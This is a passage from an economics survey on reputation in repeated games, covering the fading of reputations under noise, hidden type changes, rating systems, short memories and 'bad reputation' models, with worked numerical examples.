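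Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, had already studied a similar case in financial markets, where insiders and market gurus profit from misleading announcements. Because their private information is unreliable, the public cannot tell a lie from an honest mistake, and a dishonest guru can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever becoming certain that he is dishonest. According to Cripps and colleagues, such a guru nevertheless reveals his type eventually, in equilibria where behaviour depends only on reputation. Both can be true because the probability the public assigns to his being honest can shrink towards zero without ever reaching it.

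The general proof must also cover equilibria in which customers respond to the record even when their opinion of the firm's type has not changed. For example, they might give up on a firm after a bad meal. Cripps and colleagues argue by contradiction, supposing that a normal firm has some chance of keeping a reputation above zero forever.

Customers cannot expect their opinion of the firm to rise or fall on average, so their beliefs eventually settle down, as in the proof of the payoff guarantee. If the firm's reputation settles above zero, customers must expect both types to serve good meals equally often. By the second assumption, they must then expect both types to make the same effort. They therefore expect even a normal firm to work hard, now and in future, and they buy the expensive product.

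The firm sees the same record as its customers, so it can infer that one more bad meal will hardly change their opinion or their purchases. Each bad outcome would have to cost the firm 2 in future business to deter slacking, but now it costs almost nothing. A normal firm would therefore slack, which contradicts what its customers expect, so its reputation cannot have settled above zero.

Customers cannot prevent this by threatening to abandon the firm after a bad meal, as they do in the arrangement worth 1.8, because they would sometimes have to carry out the threat. A normal firm would then slack while a committed one kept working hard, and customers could tell them apart by their meals. As long as such punishments may still happen, the firm's reputation has not settled.

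Each lapse does little harm to the firm's reputation because customers can easily attribute it to bad luck. But a long series of lapses makes bad meals more frequent, and customers eventually notice.

### When customers can see effort

Without noise, a reputation can last forever. In an example from Mailath, customers assign a probability of 89 per cent to a firm being the normal type, 1 per cent to it being a type that always works hard and 10 per cent to it being a type that always slacks. Customers buy the expensive product until they see a lapse, which proves that the firm is not committed to hard work. The threat of losing their trust forever keeps a normal firm working hard if the discount factor is at least one half.

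High effort in the first period rules out the type that always slacks and raises the firm's reputation from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent. The reputation then stays at that level permanently, because the normal and committed types behave identically. Customers never learn which of the two they face, and they don't need to. The reputation is tiny, and the normal type keeps exerting high effort because it would otherwise lose all future business.

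This protection fails for a reputation based on a lottery, even if customers see every choice. If the commitment type works hard three quarters of the time, one slack period does not rule it out, because that type slacks a quarter of the time. Each choice is therefore only a noisy signal of the lottery, so Cripps and colleagues' theorem applies. A firm that earns more than 2 by imitating such a type will eventually lose that reputation.

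### A reputation that can last under noise

The requirement that customers have only one best reply excludes a commitment type that works hard exactly half the time. Customers who face this type are indifferent between the two products, and a normal firm can sometimes behave just like this type forever.

In the equilibrium that Cripps and colleagues construct, the firm chooses high or low effort with equal probability every period, and each customer looks only at the previous outcome. She always buys the expensive product after a good outcome but buys it less often after a bad one. For example, suppose a good outcome has probability 0.9 after high effort and 0.2 after low effort, and the discount factor is 0.9. If customers buy the expensive product about 21 per cent of the time after a bad outcome, slacking lowers the chance of selling it next period by 0.7 × 0.79, or about 0.56. That sale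 is worth 2 to the firm, so the discounted loss is 0.9 × 2 × 0.56, or about 1. This equals the firm's gain from slacking, so the firm is indifferent between high and low effort.

This construction needs a clear signal. If low effort produced a good outcome with probability 0.4, as in the running example, it would cost the firm only 0.9 even if customers always bought the expensive product after a good outcome and never after a bad one.

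This kind of reputation is permanent because a firm that customers knew to be normal could do the same, so customers' doubt about a firm's type adds nothing to its payoff.

### How slowly a reputation can fade

The theorem does not specify how fast a reputation declines, but a simple calculation shows how slow the decline can be. Suppose a normal firm slacks at random in 5 per cent of periods, whatever its record, and customers know that normal firms do this. A normal firm then serves a good meal with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.875, while a committed firm does so with probability 0.9. If the firm's reputation is 90 per cent, a good meal raises it to 90.3 per cent and a bad one lowers it to 87.8 per cent.

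Relative entropy, which gave the number of distrustful periods in Gossner's bound, also gives the rate of decline. The logarithm of the odds that the firm is committed falls on average by

0.875 ln(0.875/0.9) + 0.125 ln(0.125/0.1) = 0.00324

per period. A reputation of 90 per cent means odds of 9 to 1 in favour, and one of 10 per cent means 9 to 1 against, so the odds must fall by a factor of 81. This takes ln 81/0.00324, or about 1,350 periods, which is nearly four years for a restaurant that serves one customer a day. Luck matters a great deal, since the standard deviation is about 940 periods.

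The table repeats the calculation for other rates of slacking.

| Share of periods in which a normal firm slacks | Reputation after one bad meal, starting from 90% | Average time for reputation to fall from 90% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89.6% | 32,000 periods |
| 5% | 87.8% | 1,350 periods |
| 10% | 85.7% | 360 periods |
| 50% | 72.0% | 19 periods |
| 100% | 60.0% | 6 periods |

A firm that slacks one fifth as often keeps its reputation more than twenty times as long. The first row also shows that a firm risks little by lapsing once when customers expect very few lapses.

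These firms are not in equilibrium. When a normal firm works hard 95 per cent of the time, customers buy the expensive product whatever the firm's record, and a firm whose customers never react would slack in every period. In equilibrium, the rate of slacking would vary with the record. Mailath wrote in 2007 that economists did not understand the detailed pattern well, even in the simplest version of the model.

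### Why the payoff guarantee still holds

Fudenberg and Levine's theorem guarantees a patient firm a payoff of nearly 2, while the theorem of Cripps and colleagues implies that the firm's expected future payoff eventually falls to 1.8 or less. Both results hold in the same game because they fix different things. Fudenberg and Levine fix the firm's starting reputation and then ask how patient it must be. Cripps and colleagues fix both its starting reputation and its patience, and then examine what happens as time passes.

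The guarantee is useful only while a firm's reputation is above some threshold, which is lower for more patient firms. By Gossner's formula, a firm with a discount factor of 0.99 needs a reputation of at least 19 per cent to be sure of 1.8, the most it could earn if customers knew it was normal. With a discount factor of 0.999, a reputation of one in 19 million is enough. However low the threshold is, a normal firm's reputation eventually falls below it.

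There is still something puzzling here, because a very patient firm cares mostly about the distant future. If the distant future is worth at most 1.8, it is not obvious how the whole game can be worth nearly 2. The answer is that a more patient firm's reputation must also last longer. Suppose that from period T onwards the firm can expect no more than 1.8. Before then it earns at most 3 per period, the highest payoff in the table, so its total payoff is at most

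(1 − δᵀ) × 3 + δᵀ × 1.8.

This must be at least as large as the guarantee. For a starting reputation of 1 per cent, the guarantee is 1.945 at δ = 0.999, so T must be at least about 130 periods. At δ = 0.9999 it must be at least about 1,800, and at δ = 0.99999 at least about 18,000. So the reputation lasts at least in proportion to the firm's patience, but it still ends for any particular firm.

Pei describes the same effect in his model of sellers with different costs. A high-cost seller profits from buyers' uncertainty only while buyers are still learning, so in the seller's best equilibria, the learning period grows without bound as the seller becomes more patient.

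A normal firm could keep its customers' trust by working hard in every period. It loses its reputation because, as Mailath points out, it does better by slacking occasionally and earning 3 instead of 2.

### When beliefs are private

In the 2004 theorem, the firm can always work out what its customers believe, because it sees everything they see. This is often unrealistic. For example, a buyer may judge a supplier partly by facts about the buyer's own operations that the supplier never learns. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004 working paper, published in a journal in 2007) extended the theorem to such cases and to counterparts who stay in the game and care about future payoffs.

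A player who does not know what its counterpart believes may not know when a lapse is safe. But if the counterpart's private information makes it act as though it trusts the player, the player receives signals of those actions. The player keeps learning about that information for as long as it affects the counterpart's behaviour, and no longer needs to know it if it stops doing so. The player eventually becomes nearly certain that the counterpart trusts it, and from then on has the same temptation to lapse as before. The argument also assumes that the signals identify the counterpart's actions.

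The extension covers Celentani and colleagues' model, in which the counterparts care about the future. The long-lived player can do even better against such counterparts than against one-time customers, but that advantage is temporary too.

Cripps and colleagues also showed that there is a limit, common to all equilibria, on how long a reputation can last. For any small probability ε, there is a period T, the same for every equilibrium, after which a normal player's reputation stays below ε with probability at least 1 − ε. If there were no such period, there would be equilibria in which reputations lasted longer and longer. Their limit would be an equilibrium with a permanent reputation, which the main theorem rules out. Because the proof works by contradiction, it does not give the value of T, which could be very large for a patient player.

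The same holds in games with a known last round, provided they are long enough. In Kreps and Wilson's model, which has no noise, a weak monopolist's reputation deters entry until the last few rounds. Under noise, a normal player's reputation has almost certainly disappeared by some fixed round T, however many rounds remain.

All of these results require the long-lived player to discount the future. Late in the game, a lapse changes beliefs only slightly, and that change may not affect the counterpart's behaviour until far in the future. A player that discounts can ignore that delayed effect. For a player that weighs all periods equally, even a slight change in beliefs could cause a large loss, so the argument no longer works.

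### What happens to a firm that really is committed

The theorem concerns normal firms that imitate committed ones. A committed firm eventually gains a reputation of 1. If the reputations of a large group of firms all settled at 0.4, customers who update correctly would be right about them on average, so 60 per cent of the firms would be normal. But no normal firm's reputation settles above 0, so no such group can exist. The same argument rules out every long-run reputation between 0 and 1, leaving normal firms at 0 and committed firms at 1.

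Customers can take as long to recognise a committed firm as to expose an imitator. If they expect a normal firm to slack 5 per cent of the time, a committed firm needs about 1,450 periods on average to raise its reputation from 10 to 90 per cent. Until then, customers may treat it much like an imitator.

A long enough record therefore reveals a player's type even under noise, but a player who can be tempted remains so. Cripps and colleagues conclude that a model of lasting reputations needs something that keeps renewing the counterparts' doubt about the player's type.

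### What customers can count on

The firm's payoff guarantee does not determine how often it works hard, which is what matters to its customers. Li and Pei (2021), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, studied how often it does so when customers see all past effort and the only commitment type always works hard. They found that the share of periods in which a very patient normal firm works hard, with later periods discounted, can be anything between a minimum and 1, depending on the equilibrium.

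In the product-choice game, their formula gives one third as the minimum share of periods with high effort. Customers must think high effort at least as likely as low effort whenever they buy the expensive product, and the firm must earn at least about 2 on average. Both conditions hold in the following case. In two thirds of periods, customers buy the expensive product and the firm works hard half the time, earning an average of 2.5. In the remaining third, customers buy the cheap product and the firm slacks, earning 1. The firm's overall average is then 2.

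The firm therefore does at least as well as if it always worked hard, but customers do worse. They earn an average of 1.33 per period, compared with 3 from a firm that always works hard and 1 from a firm that nobody trusts. A customer who knew only that a firm was patient and had a reputation to protect could not tell which of these equilibria she was in.

The same gap appears in Li and Pei's example of a government that would like to promise moderate taxes. Suppose citizens decide whether to pay 0.2 to make an investment that yields 1, and the government then takes either a normal tax of 0.3 or everything. In the best equilibrium for citizens, they always invest, the government always charges the normal tax, and each citizen gains 0.5. In the worst equilibrium, citizens invest in only three periods out of eight, and when they do, the government takes everything about 71 per cent of the time,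 so citizens gain nothing on average. The government gets an average of 0.3 in both equilibria.

Cripps and colleagues wrote that, under noise, every equilibrium of the product-choice game with a patient firm begins with a long stretch of play close to high effort and the expensive product. Li and Pei show that a payoff of nearly 2 for the firm does not by itself imply such a stretch, at least when customers can see effort.

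Li and Pei's formula also implies that demanding customers are better protected. Suppose a tax of one third on the expensive product means customers buy it only if they expect high effort at least two thirds of the time. The minimum share of high effort then rises from one third to one half. Customers' average payoff in the worst equilibrium rises from 1.33 to 1.5, even after they pay the tax, because the firm must work harder to sell the product as often as it needs to.

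These shares are averages over everything that could happen in an equilibrium, so someone watching a single firm cannot use them to predict its behaviour. Li and Pei suggest comparing a chain store's branches in separate towns whose customers do not hear about one another.

Under noise, customers' prospects also depend on when they arrive, and Cripps and colleagues note that customers may prefer particular places in the queue. They also note that an outsider studying an established relationship often does not know how long it has lasted, and so may not know whether the firm's reputation still influences its behaviour.

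## Models in which a reputation survives

The proof by Cripps and colleagues that reputations fade under noise assumes that customers see the firm's whole record and that the firm's type never changes. Economists have dropped one or the other assumption to build models in which reputations last. In some models, the firm's type can change without customers noticing. In others, customers see only a rating or a few recent transactions.

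### Types that change

In Bengt Holmström's model of managers' careers, published in 1999, employers do not know how able a manager is, so he works hard to appear able. As they become surer of his ability, each new result affects their opinion less, and he works less. But if his ability keeps changing, employers have to keep watching his results, and he still has a reason to work.

*Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2001) models a market with competent firms, which can choose high or low effort, and inept firms, which can only choose low effort. A firm's reputation is the probability that it is competent. Firms occasionally leave the market, and a newcomer of either kind takes over the departing firm's reputation.

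In a numerical example, competent firms always work hard, and a meal is good with the usual probabilities of 0.9 after high effort and 0.4 after low effort. Customers pay more when the firm's reputation is better. In each period a new owner may take over unnoticed, and half of new owners are competent. The table shows the best reputation that a long run of good meals can produce, and how far one bad meal lowers it.

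| Chance of a takeover each period | Best possible reputation | Reputation after one bad meal | Chance that the same owner is still there ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99% |
| 1% | 99.1% | 94.4% | 90% |
| 10% | 91.4% | 62.5% | 35% |
| 50% | 65.5% | 37.0% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 52.1% | 46.5% | almost none |

Without takeovers, a bad meal eventually has no effect on the firm's reputation. With a 1 per cent chance of a takeover, customers can never rule out that the firm has a new, inept owner, so a bad meal lowers its reputation by nearly 5 percentage points. With a 10 per cent chance, the drop is 29 points.

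Beyond that, takeovers start to do harm. At 50 per cent, a bad meal still strongly affects the next customer, but the owner has only an even chance of being there to suffer from it. At 90 per cent, someone else probably made yesterday's meal, and customers rightly give it little weight. Even at low rates, the uncertainty that keeps a competent firm working also keeps it from ever earning complete trust.

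Mailath and Samuelson (1998), in *Your Reputation Is Who You're Not, Not Who You'd Like To Be*, describe a firm building this kind of reputation by separating itself from inept firms, whereas in the earlier theorems a normal firm imitates one committed to hard work. They also found that a competent firm that separates itself this way may not always choose the most efficient level of effort.

Hidden takeovers help in the model with commitment types too. Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, derived two lower bounds on the long-lived player's payoff, one at the start of the game and one after every possible record. Both bounds approach the Stackelberg payoff as the player becomes patient and takeovers become rare at suitable rates, provided that counterparts consider a wide enough range of types possible. The rates are suitable, for example, when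 the players repeat the game very frequently.

The entropy calculation behind Gossner's earlier bound shows how this works in the product-choice game. Call the chance of a takeover λ, and let one new owner in a hundred be committed to high effort. However bad the firm's record, its reputation cannot fall below λ/100, because a committed owner may have just arrived. This limits the surprise that customers can experience before they trust a firm that works hard. But customers also have to allow for the chance that a committed owner has since left, which adds about λ to the allowance in every period. After any record, a normal firm can therefore count on at least

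2 − 11.9 × [(1 − δ) ln(100/λ) + λ],

where δ includes the risk that the owner loses its place. For an owner whose discount factor would be 0.9999 without takeovers, the guarantee is 1.96 if the chance of a takeover is only one in a trillion. It peaks at about 1.98 when that chance is around six in a million, and falls to 1.84 at one in a thousand. At one in a hundred it is below 1, which the firm could get by always slacking.

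Changing types can also explain how trust returns after a betrayal. Phelan (2001), in *Public Trust and Government Betrayal*, modelled governments in less developed countries, where betrayals are erratic and public trust recovers only gradually. If a government's type could never change, one visible betrayal would permanently mark it as untrustworthy. If instead there were a 5 per cent chance each year that a new type took over, with even odds that it was trustworthy, citizens would put the probability of a trustworthy government at 2.5 per cent one year after a betrayal and 20 per cent after ten years, before counting any good behaviour since.

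In *Reputation-driven industry dynamics*, Vial and Zurita (2013) extended the idea of hidden takeovers to a competitive market that anyone can enter. In the long run, new entrants have the lowest reputation of any active firm, and younger firms are more likely to leave than older ones.

### Counterparts who choose the replacement

In all of the models above, replacement is random and unobserved. In *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025), the short-lived players are instead voters who see an incumbent's past results and either keep him or replace him with a new politician drawn from a pool. Some politicians are good types who always work hard. The others are opportunists, who get a payoff of 1 for each period in office, minus κ if they work hard. A politician who loses office never returns.

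Suppose voters remove an incumbent after every bad result because they expect that an opportunist would stop trying if he stayed on. With the usual probabilities, an incumbent then survives each period with probability 0.9 if he works and 0.4 if he slacks. At δ = 0.9, this gap keeps an opportunist working if κ is below about 0.70. Everyone who holds office then works hard from the start, though good politicians also lose office through bad luck.

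Kartik and colleagues show that whenever this favourable equilibrium exists, there are others in which opportunists keep returning to office and slacking, however long the game lasts. In these equilibria, voters sometimes remove an incumbent who is more likely than a newcomer to be a good type, because an opportunist with his record is much more likely to slack than a new one. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what voters and politicians expect of each other.

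If κ is above the threshold, nothing can make opportunists work hard all the time, but every equilibrium still ends with a good politician who stays in office and works hard forever. Each opportunist eventually builds up a record so bad that voters prefer to try a newcomer. Each good politician has some chance of reaching a reputation high enough to be safe from replacement, and eventually one does. Voters can therefore protect themselves by using records to sort politicians, without having to make opportunists behave well. This works only if the pool contains good types, and the theorem does not limit how many bad incumbents voters must go through first.

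Kartik and colleagues list competition between long-lived players as another way to sustain a reputation. A customer with several good restaurants to choose from can switch after only a slight change of opinion, so even a restaurant with a strong reputation can lose business after a bad meal.

### Ratings that hide part of the record

Customers can also stay uncertain because they see less. Ekmekci (2011), in *Sustainable reputations with rating systems*, studied a product-choice game in which buyers cannot see past outcomes. A central mechanism observes them all and announces one of a limited number of ratings each period. He proved that if the seller might be a commitment type, some rating system has an equilibrium in which the seller's expected payoff is almost its Stackelberg payoff after every history.

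A simpler rating than his shows why hiding information can help. In this example, a platform gives a restaurant a star whenever its last three meals were all good. Customers see whether there is a star, but not the individual outcomes or how long the restaurant has been open. They buy the expensive product if there is a star and the cheap one otherwise.

A patient normal firm does best by working hard except just after a bad meal, when it is three good meals away from a star and effort is not worthwhile. Effort becomes worthwhile again once the firm has served one good meal. A firm that behaves this way has a star 65 per cent of the time and always works hard when it has one, so customers are right to trust the star. Without a star, it works hard only 43 per cent of the time, so customers are right to buy the cheap product.

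Neither the firm nor its customers have a reason to change their behaviour, and the arrangement can last forever. If a tenth of all firms are committed to high effort, a firm's reputation is 11 per cent when it has a star and 8 per cent when it does not, however many customers it has served.

If the platform instead published every outcome, customers would realise that a firm with one or two good meals since its last bad one is working hard to get its star back, and they would buy the expensive product immediately. The penalty for a bad meal would then last only until the next good one. For any discount factor below 1, that penalty is smaller than what the firm saves by slacking, so the firm would slack and customers would stop trusting it. The star prevents this by making customers wait to buy the expensive product even after the firm has started working hard again.

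With the star, the firm earns about 1.50 per period on average, less than the 1.8 it could earn in the best equilibrium with a full record and no commitment types. Ekmekci found that no form of censorship can raise the attainable payoffs unless buyers think the seller might be a commitment type. If they do, a well-designed rating can bring the seller close to its Stackelberg payoff. Other ratings he constructed make almost all buyers better off and the seller worse off.

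Unlike Ekmekci's buyers, who understand exactly what each rating implies about the seller, the buyers in *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) take a score at face value. A seller of refurbished phones decides whether to admit that a phone is poor, and buyers rely on a score computed from a censored sample of feedback. The score gives each new rating a fixed weight. If that weight is 10 per cent, a rating has less than a tenth of its original influence after 22 further ratings. Because the score never settles, the seller always has a reason to protect it. The seller can also repair any damage to it, and one aim of the paper is to find out whether this encourages sellers to build up a good score and then exploit it.

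### Short memories

Economists had already found such cycles in models with short records. In a 2011 model by Qingmin Liu, customers have to pay to look up a firm's past conduct, so they look back only a limited distance. In a 2014 model by Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz, customers see the firm's last K actions in order. In both models, a normal firm builds a clean recent record, exploits the resulting trust, and then works hard again until customers can no longer see its lapses.

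*Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2023) gives conditions under which these cycles never happen. In the model, customers see how many times the firm chose each action in the last K periods, but not in what order, and they do not know how long the firm has been in business. Effort also costs the firm less when customers trust it. Pei gives the example of after-sales service, which may be cheaper to provide for a high-end product that rarely breaks down.

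A firm that has lost its customers' trust will work to regain it only if they will then trust it more. But if a trusted firm loses less by working hard, a firm that is willing to work hard to regain trust should be even more willing to do so once it has it. Pei proves that when customers cannot see the order of the firm's past actions, it is never optimal for the firm to lose a clean record and later restore it. The firm therefore slacks with a clean record at most once. A customer who does not know the date thinks it very unlikely that she has arrived just then, so a clean record is enough to convince her that the firm will work hard.

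This gives a patient firm at least its commitment payoff in every equilibrium, however short the customers' memories are. Suppose effort costs the firm 1 when it sells the expensive product and 1.1 when it sells the cheap one, and one firm in a hundred is committed to high effort. With a discount factor of δ = 0.999, Pei's formula guarantees the firm 1.998 if customers see only its last action, and 1.979 if they see its last ten.

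Two assumptions separate this result from the cycles of Liu and Skrzypacz, and Pei also examined what happens when only one of them changes.

| | Customers see only totals | Customers see the exact order |
|---|---|---|
| Effort costs less when customers trust the firm | No cycles in any equilibrium. The patient firm gets at least its commitment payoff for any K. | An equilibrium without cycles always exists. If K is large and commitment types are rare, there are also equilibria with cycles that are worse for both sides. |
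| Effort costs more when customers trust the firm | Spending and rebuilding trust can be optimal. The firm may get less than its commitment payoff if the difference in cost is large. | Cycles occur in every stationary equilibrium. The patient firm gets at least its commitment payoff if K is large enough. |

The running example lies on the boundary between the two rows, because effort always costs the firm 1. Pei shows that in this case too, it can be optimal for the firm to use up trust and then rebuild it.

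In the top left case, customers can be worse off if their memories are longer. Suppose customers buy the expensive product only if they think the chance of high effort is at least 90 per cent. If they can see ten past actions, a normal firm can slack once every ten periods. Each customer then sees one lapse, which proves that the firm is not a commitment type, but she buys anyway because she calculates that the chance of a lapse today is only one in ten. If customers could see only five actions, a firm that slacked once every five periods would have a one in five chance of slacking today, and they would refuse to buy.

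By Pei's formula, these customers get high effort in almost every period of every equilibrium if they see at most nine actions. Customers who need only even odds, like those in the running example, are assured of this only if they see a single action. Li and Pei had shown that with a complete record, customers in the running example could get high effort as little as a third of the time.

The categories in the record also matter. Pei finds that if a firm can choose high, medium or low effort, it is best to show customers only how often it chose high effort. Customers will then assume that anything else was low effort, since a firm that gets no credit for medium effort has no reason to choose it. But if the record puts high and medium effort in the same category, normal firms never choose high effort.

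Noise limits how far these results apply. Liu and Skrzypacz assume that customers see past actions exactly, and Pei extends his results only to cases where mistakes are rare. In the running example, a firm that slacks still satisfies four customers in ten, so a record of one meal is poor evidence of its effort. Shortening a record also does not always change behaviour. Sperisen (2015), in *Essays on Reputation and Repeated Games*, studied a game in which reputation harms everyone, and found that if customers see enough recent history, the equilibrium behaviour under a full record remains possible.

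### What the record-keeper has to do

A record-keeper can benefit from changing types only if it keeps the same record attached to a name when the owner changes and does not announce the change. If customers knew about every takeover, they would judge each owner separately and eventually learn its type. The record-keeper also has little control over how often takeovers happen. Whether updating an AI model under an unchanged name counts as such a takeover is a question for later.

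By contrast, Kartik and colleagues' solution requires that voters know when a new politician takes office, so they can judge him on his own record, and that they have the power to remove him.

A rating such as the star requires the platform to see every outcome, apply a fixed rule and keep customers from reconstructing the full record. Anyone who could look up the last three reviews would know when a firm without a star was working hard, and would buy from it too soon. Short records have the same weakness if customers keep their own copies. Pei's result also requires the record-keeper to hide the order of events. In his example, eBay did this by showing totals for the last six months without the timing of each rating. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025) summarises related work on communities whose members meet at random, where the forms of cooperation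 that can last depend on how much information a record retains and the rule for updating it.

Rewards attached directly to a rating can undermine it. In the model of *Suspicious Perfection* (2026), sellers can display a better rating than they earned, and they are rewarded for it whether or not buyers believe it. For example, if 100 sellers earned five stars, 90 of them good, and another 100 inflated their ratings to five stars, 40 of them good, the share of good sellers among those with five stars falls from 90 to 65 per cent. If 75 per cent of four-star sellers are good, buyers should now prefer four stars to five. The inflated sellers may still keep their five stars for the reward.

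The record-keeper may prefer a less accurate record. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (2025) models a platform that pays for the accuracy of its reputation system. Buyers and good sellers benefit from accuracy, but the platform has little reason to improve it and may profit from making good and bad sellers harder to tell apart. Similarly, a platform that earns a commission on expensive products would gain today by giving the star to a firm with only two good meals in a row, so customers can rely on the star only if the platform is committed to its own rule.

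## Models in which a record backfires, is erased or is abandoned

In most of the models so far, a player who wants a good record behaves as its customers would like, at least for a while. But if the conduct that looks good differs from the conduct that customers need, a player who cares about its record may serve them worse than one who doesn't. A player may also be able to delete a bad record or take a new name, which makes everyone's record less informative.

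### The honest mechanic

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) uses the example of a car mechanic to show that the wish to look good can destroy all the value of a business. *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024) sets out the argument step by step.

A car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. If the motorist does not hire him, both get 0. If she does, her payoff is 1 from the right repair and −2 from the wrong one. (The argument works for any numbers as long as the loss is larger than the gain.) A good mechanic has the same payoffs as the motorist, so he wants to do the right repair. A bad mechanic replaces the engine every time. Each motorist comes only once, and she knows which repairs he did for earlier customers but not which repairs they needed.

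If there were no later customers, a good mechanic would do the right repair. The motorist would hire him as long as the chance that he was bad was no more than two thirds.

Suppose there are many customers and the chance that the mechanic is bad is one in a hundred. An honest mechanic replaces the engine half the time and a bad one always does, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad, which start at 1 to 99. Seven replacements in a row raise the odds to 128 to 99. An eighth raises them to 256 to 99, a probability of 72 per cent, and nobody will hire him again.

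A good mechanic has replaced seven engines in a row, all of them worn out, and his next customer needs a new engine too. If he replaces it, he earns 1 today and nothing afterwards. If he does a tune-up, he loses 2 today but proves that he is good, because a bad mechanic never does tune-ups. If motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good, he then earns 1 in every later period. The tune-up is better for him if −2(1 − δ) + δ > 1 − δ, which holds when δ > 3/4.

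The eighth customer therefore expects a tune-up whatever her car needs, which is worth −0.5 to her on average, so she does not hire him. The seventh replacement would then already put him out of business, so he would avoid that one too, and the seventh customer would stay away. The same reasoning applies to each earlier customer, back to the first. Nobody ever hires the mechanic, although he is almost certainly good and would like to be honest.

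This version of the argument assumes that motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good. Wolitzky notes that without this assumption there are equilibria in which they sometimes hire him, but his payoff still approaches 0 as he becomes more patient. If proving himself brought in much more business, he would do unnecessary tune-ups to get it, so motorists can hire him only rarely even once they know he is good.

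In the product-choice game, a firm shows that it is good by working hard, which its customers also want, whereas the mechanic does so by refusing to replace engines, which harms customers who need new ones. Wolitzky traces the idea to a 1990 model of financial advisers by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein. If everyone thinks one asset is very likely to be the better buy, an adviser who recommends it looks competent, so she may recommend it even when her own information favours the other.

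### When customers can walk away

Mailath and Samuelson's purchase game, described earlier, has an equilibrium in which nobody buys and the firm never gets a chance to prove itself. The mechanic's position is worse, because a patient mechanic does badly in every equilibrium. Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, identified the features that produce this result:

- Customers can choose not to participate, and later customers then learn nothing about the player's conduct.
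- Customers participate only if some "friendly" action, such as an honest repair, is likely enough.
- Some signals point to a bad type but can also follow friendly actions, as an engine replacement can.
- The player can make these signals less likely by doing something unfriendly, such as a tune-up for every car.
- Customers have no harsher punishment than staying away.

If customers also think that a bad type is possible, and types committed to friendly actions are unlikely enough, a very patient player can earn little more than it would with no customers. Ely and colleagues apply this result to expert advisers such as doctors and stockbrokers, and economists have since tested it in the laboratory.

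The last condition, on types, is easier to meet than it sounds. In the earlier theorems, a tiny chance that the firm was committed to high effort guaranteed a patient firm a good payoff. Here, motorists will always hire the mechanic if they think there is more than a one in three chance that he is committed to honest repairs. But if both kinds of commitment type are rare, the honest kind must be vastly more likely than the bad kind to prevent the collapse, and the required ratio grows without limit as both become rarer. A good mechanic gains little from the chance of being taken for a committed honest one, because his problem is to avoid looking like a bad one.

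Ely and colleagues found that the effect persists even if later customers hear whether each repair worked, unless what they hear is perfectly accurate. It disappears if customers can see both what the car needed and what the mechanic did, or if he can visibly give money away. With the payoffs above, a gift worth more than 0.5 makes him worth hiring even if he does the same repair on every car. The gift also shows that he is good, because a bad mechanic never gives gifts.

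Ely and Välimäki also showed that these losses can be avoided when all parties have long-run objectives. A motorist who expects more breakdowns may gain from trying a mechanic they doubt, while a one-time customer has no reason to do so for information that only later customers will use.

Counterparts can sometimes end the game. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) gives the example of a speculative attack that topples a central bank. A patient player may therefore be forced out before it has earned anyone's trust. If each of the 27 distrustful customers in Gossner's bound had a one in ten chance of putting the firm out of business, the firm would have a 6 per cent chance of surviving them all.

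### When customers follow one another

Trust can also come too late when customers cannot stop the flow of information. Pei (2020), in *Reputation Building under Observational Learning*, starts from markets in developing countries, such as those for malaria drugs and milk powder, where buyers have long expected poor quality. In his model, buyers see whether each earlier buyer trusted the seller, but see the seller's actions only from the last K periods. The seller may be a type that always supplies high quality.

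A trusted seller earns 2 from high quality and 3 from low quality. Without trust, he loses 1 from high quality and earns 0 from low quality. Pei shows that for any K, and however patient the seller is, there are equilibria in which he earns no more than 0 on average.

A simplified version with K = 1 shows how this happens. Buyers start out distrustful. If the seller supplied low quality last time, the next buyer does not trust him, and if he supplied high quality, she trusts him with a small probability r. Once one buyer has trusted him, all later buyers see that she did and trust him too. From then on he supplies high quality and earns 2 per period.

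For a seller whom buyers do not yet trust, high quality costs 1 today and brings a chance r of a future worth 2/(1 − δ) from the next period on. He is willing to supply it if δ × r × 2/(1 − δ) = 1, so r can be as low as (1 − δ)/2δ. This is 5.6 per cent if δ = 0.9 but only 0.05 per cent if δ = 0.999. A seller who always supplies high quality therefore waits 18 periods on average for trust in the first case and about 2,000 in the second. His losses while waiting cancel his later profits, so he gains nothing from being patient.

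In the earlier theorems, all later customers could use every good meal as evidence. Here, later buyers never see most of the seller's actions. They can learn about them only from earlier buyers' choices, which hardly depended on what the seller did.

Buyers' distrust fades in time. Pei proves that a seller who keeps up his reputation eventually earns at least K/(K + 1) of his commitment payoff (half if K = 1, 91 per cent if K = 10), but reaching that level takes a long time.

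Inspecting a small fraction of products rules out these bad equilibria, provided that only high-quality products can get the inspector's certificate. Showing buyers a few more past actions does not rule them out. Suppose inspectors check one product in a hundred, and a buyer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of high quality. If she sees a certificate, she is sure of the quality and buys. Later buyers learn from her purchase, and this learning does not slow down as the seller becomes more patient. If inspectors only issued warnings about bad products, seeing no warning would raise her estimate from 10 to 10.1 per cent, which would not change her decision.

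### Records that the firm can erase

Online sellers sometimes bribe or threaten customers to remove bad reviews. In Pei (2023), *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, an honest firm always works hard and never erases anything, while an opportunistic firm can slack and then pay to erase the evidence. Customers see the actions that remain on the record, but not how many the firm has erased or how old the firm is.

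Suppose the firm has the payoffs of the product-choice game, and erasing a period's record costs it 0.2. If it slacks and erases the result, it saves 1 on effort, so it is 0.8 better off today and its record is unchanged. It will therefore work hard only if one more good review is worth at least 0.8 in future profits. A firm that slacks and erases forever earns at most 2.8 per period, and one that nobody trusts earns 1. With δ = 0.99, the difference adds up to 180 over the firm's life, so the firm has reason to collect at most about 220 good reviews.

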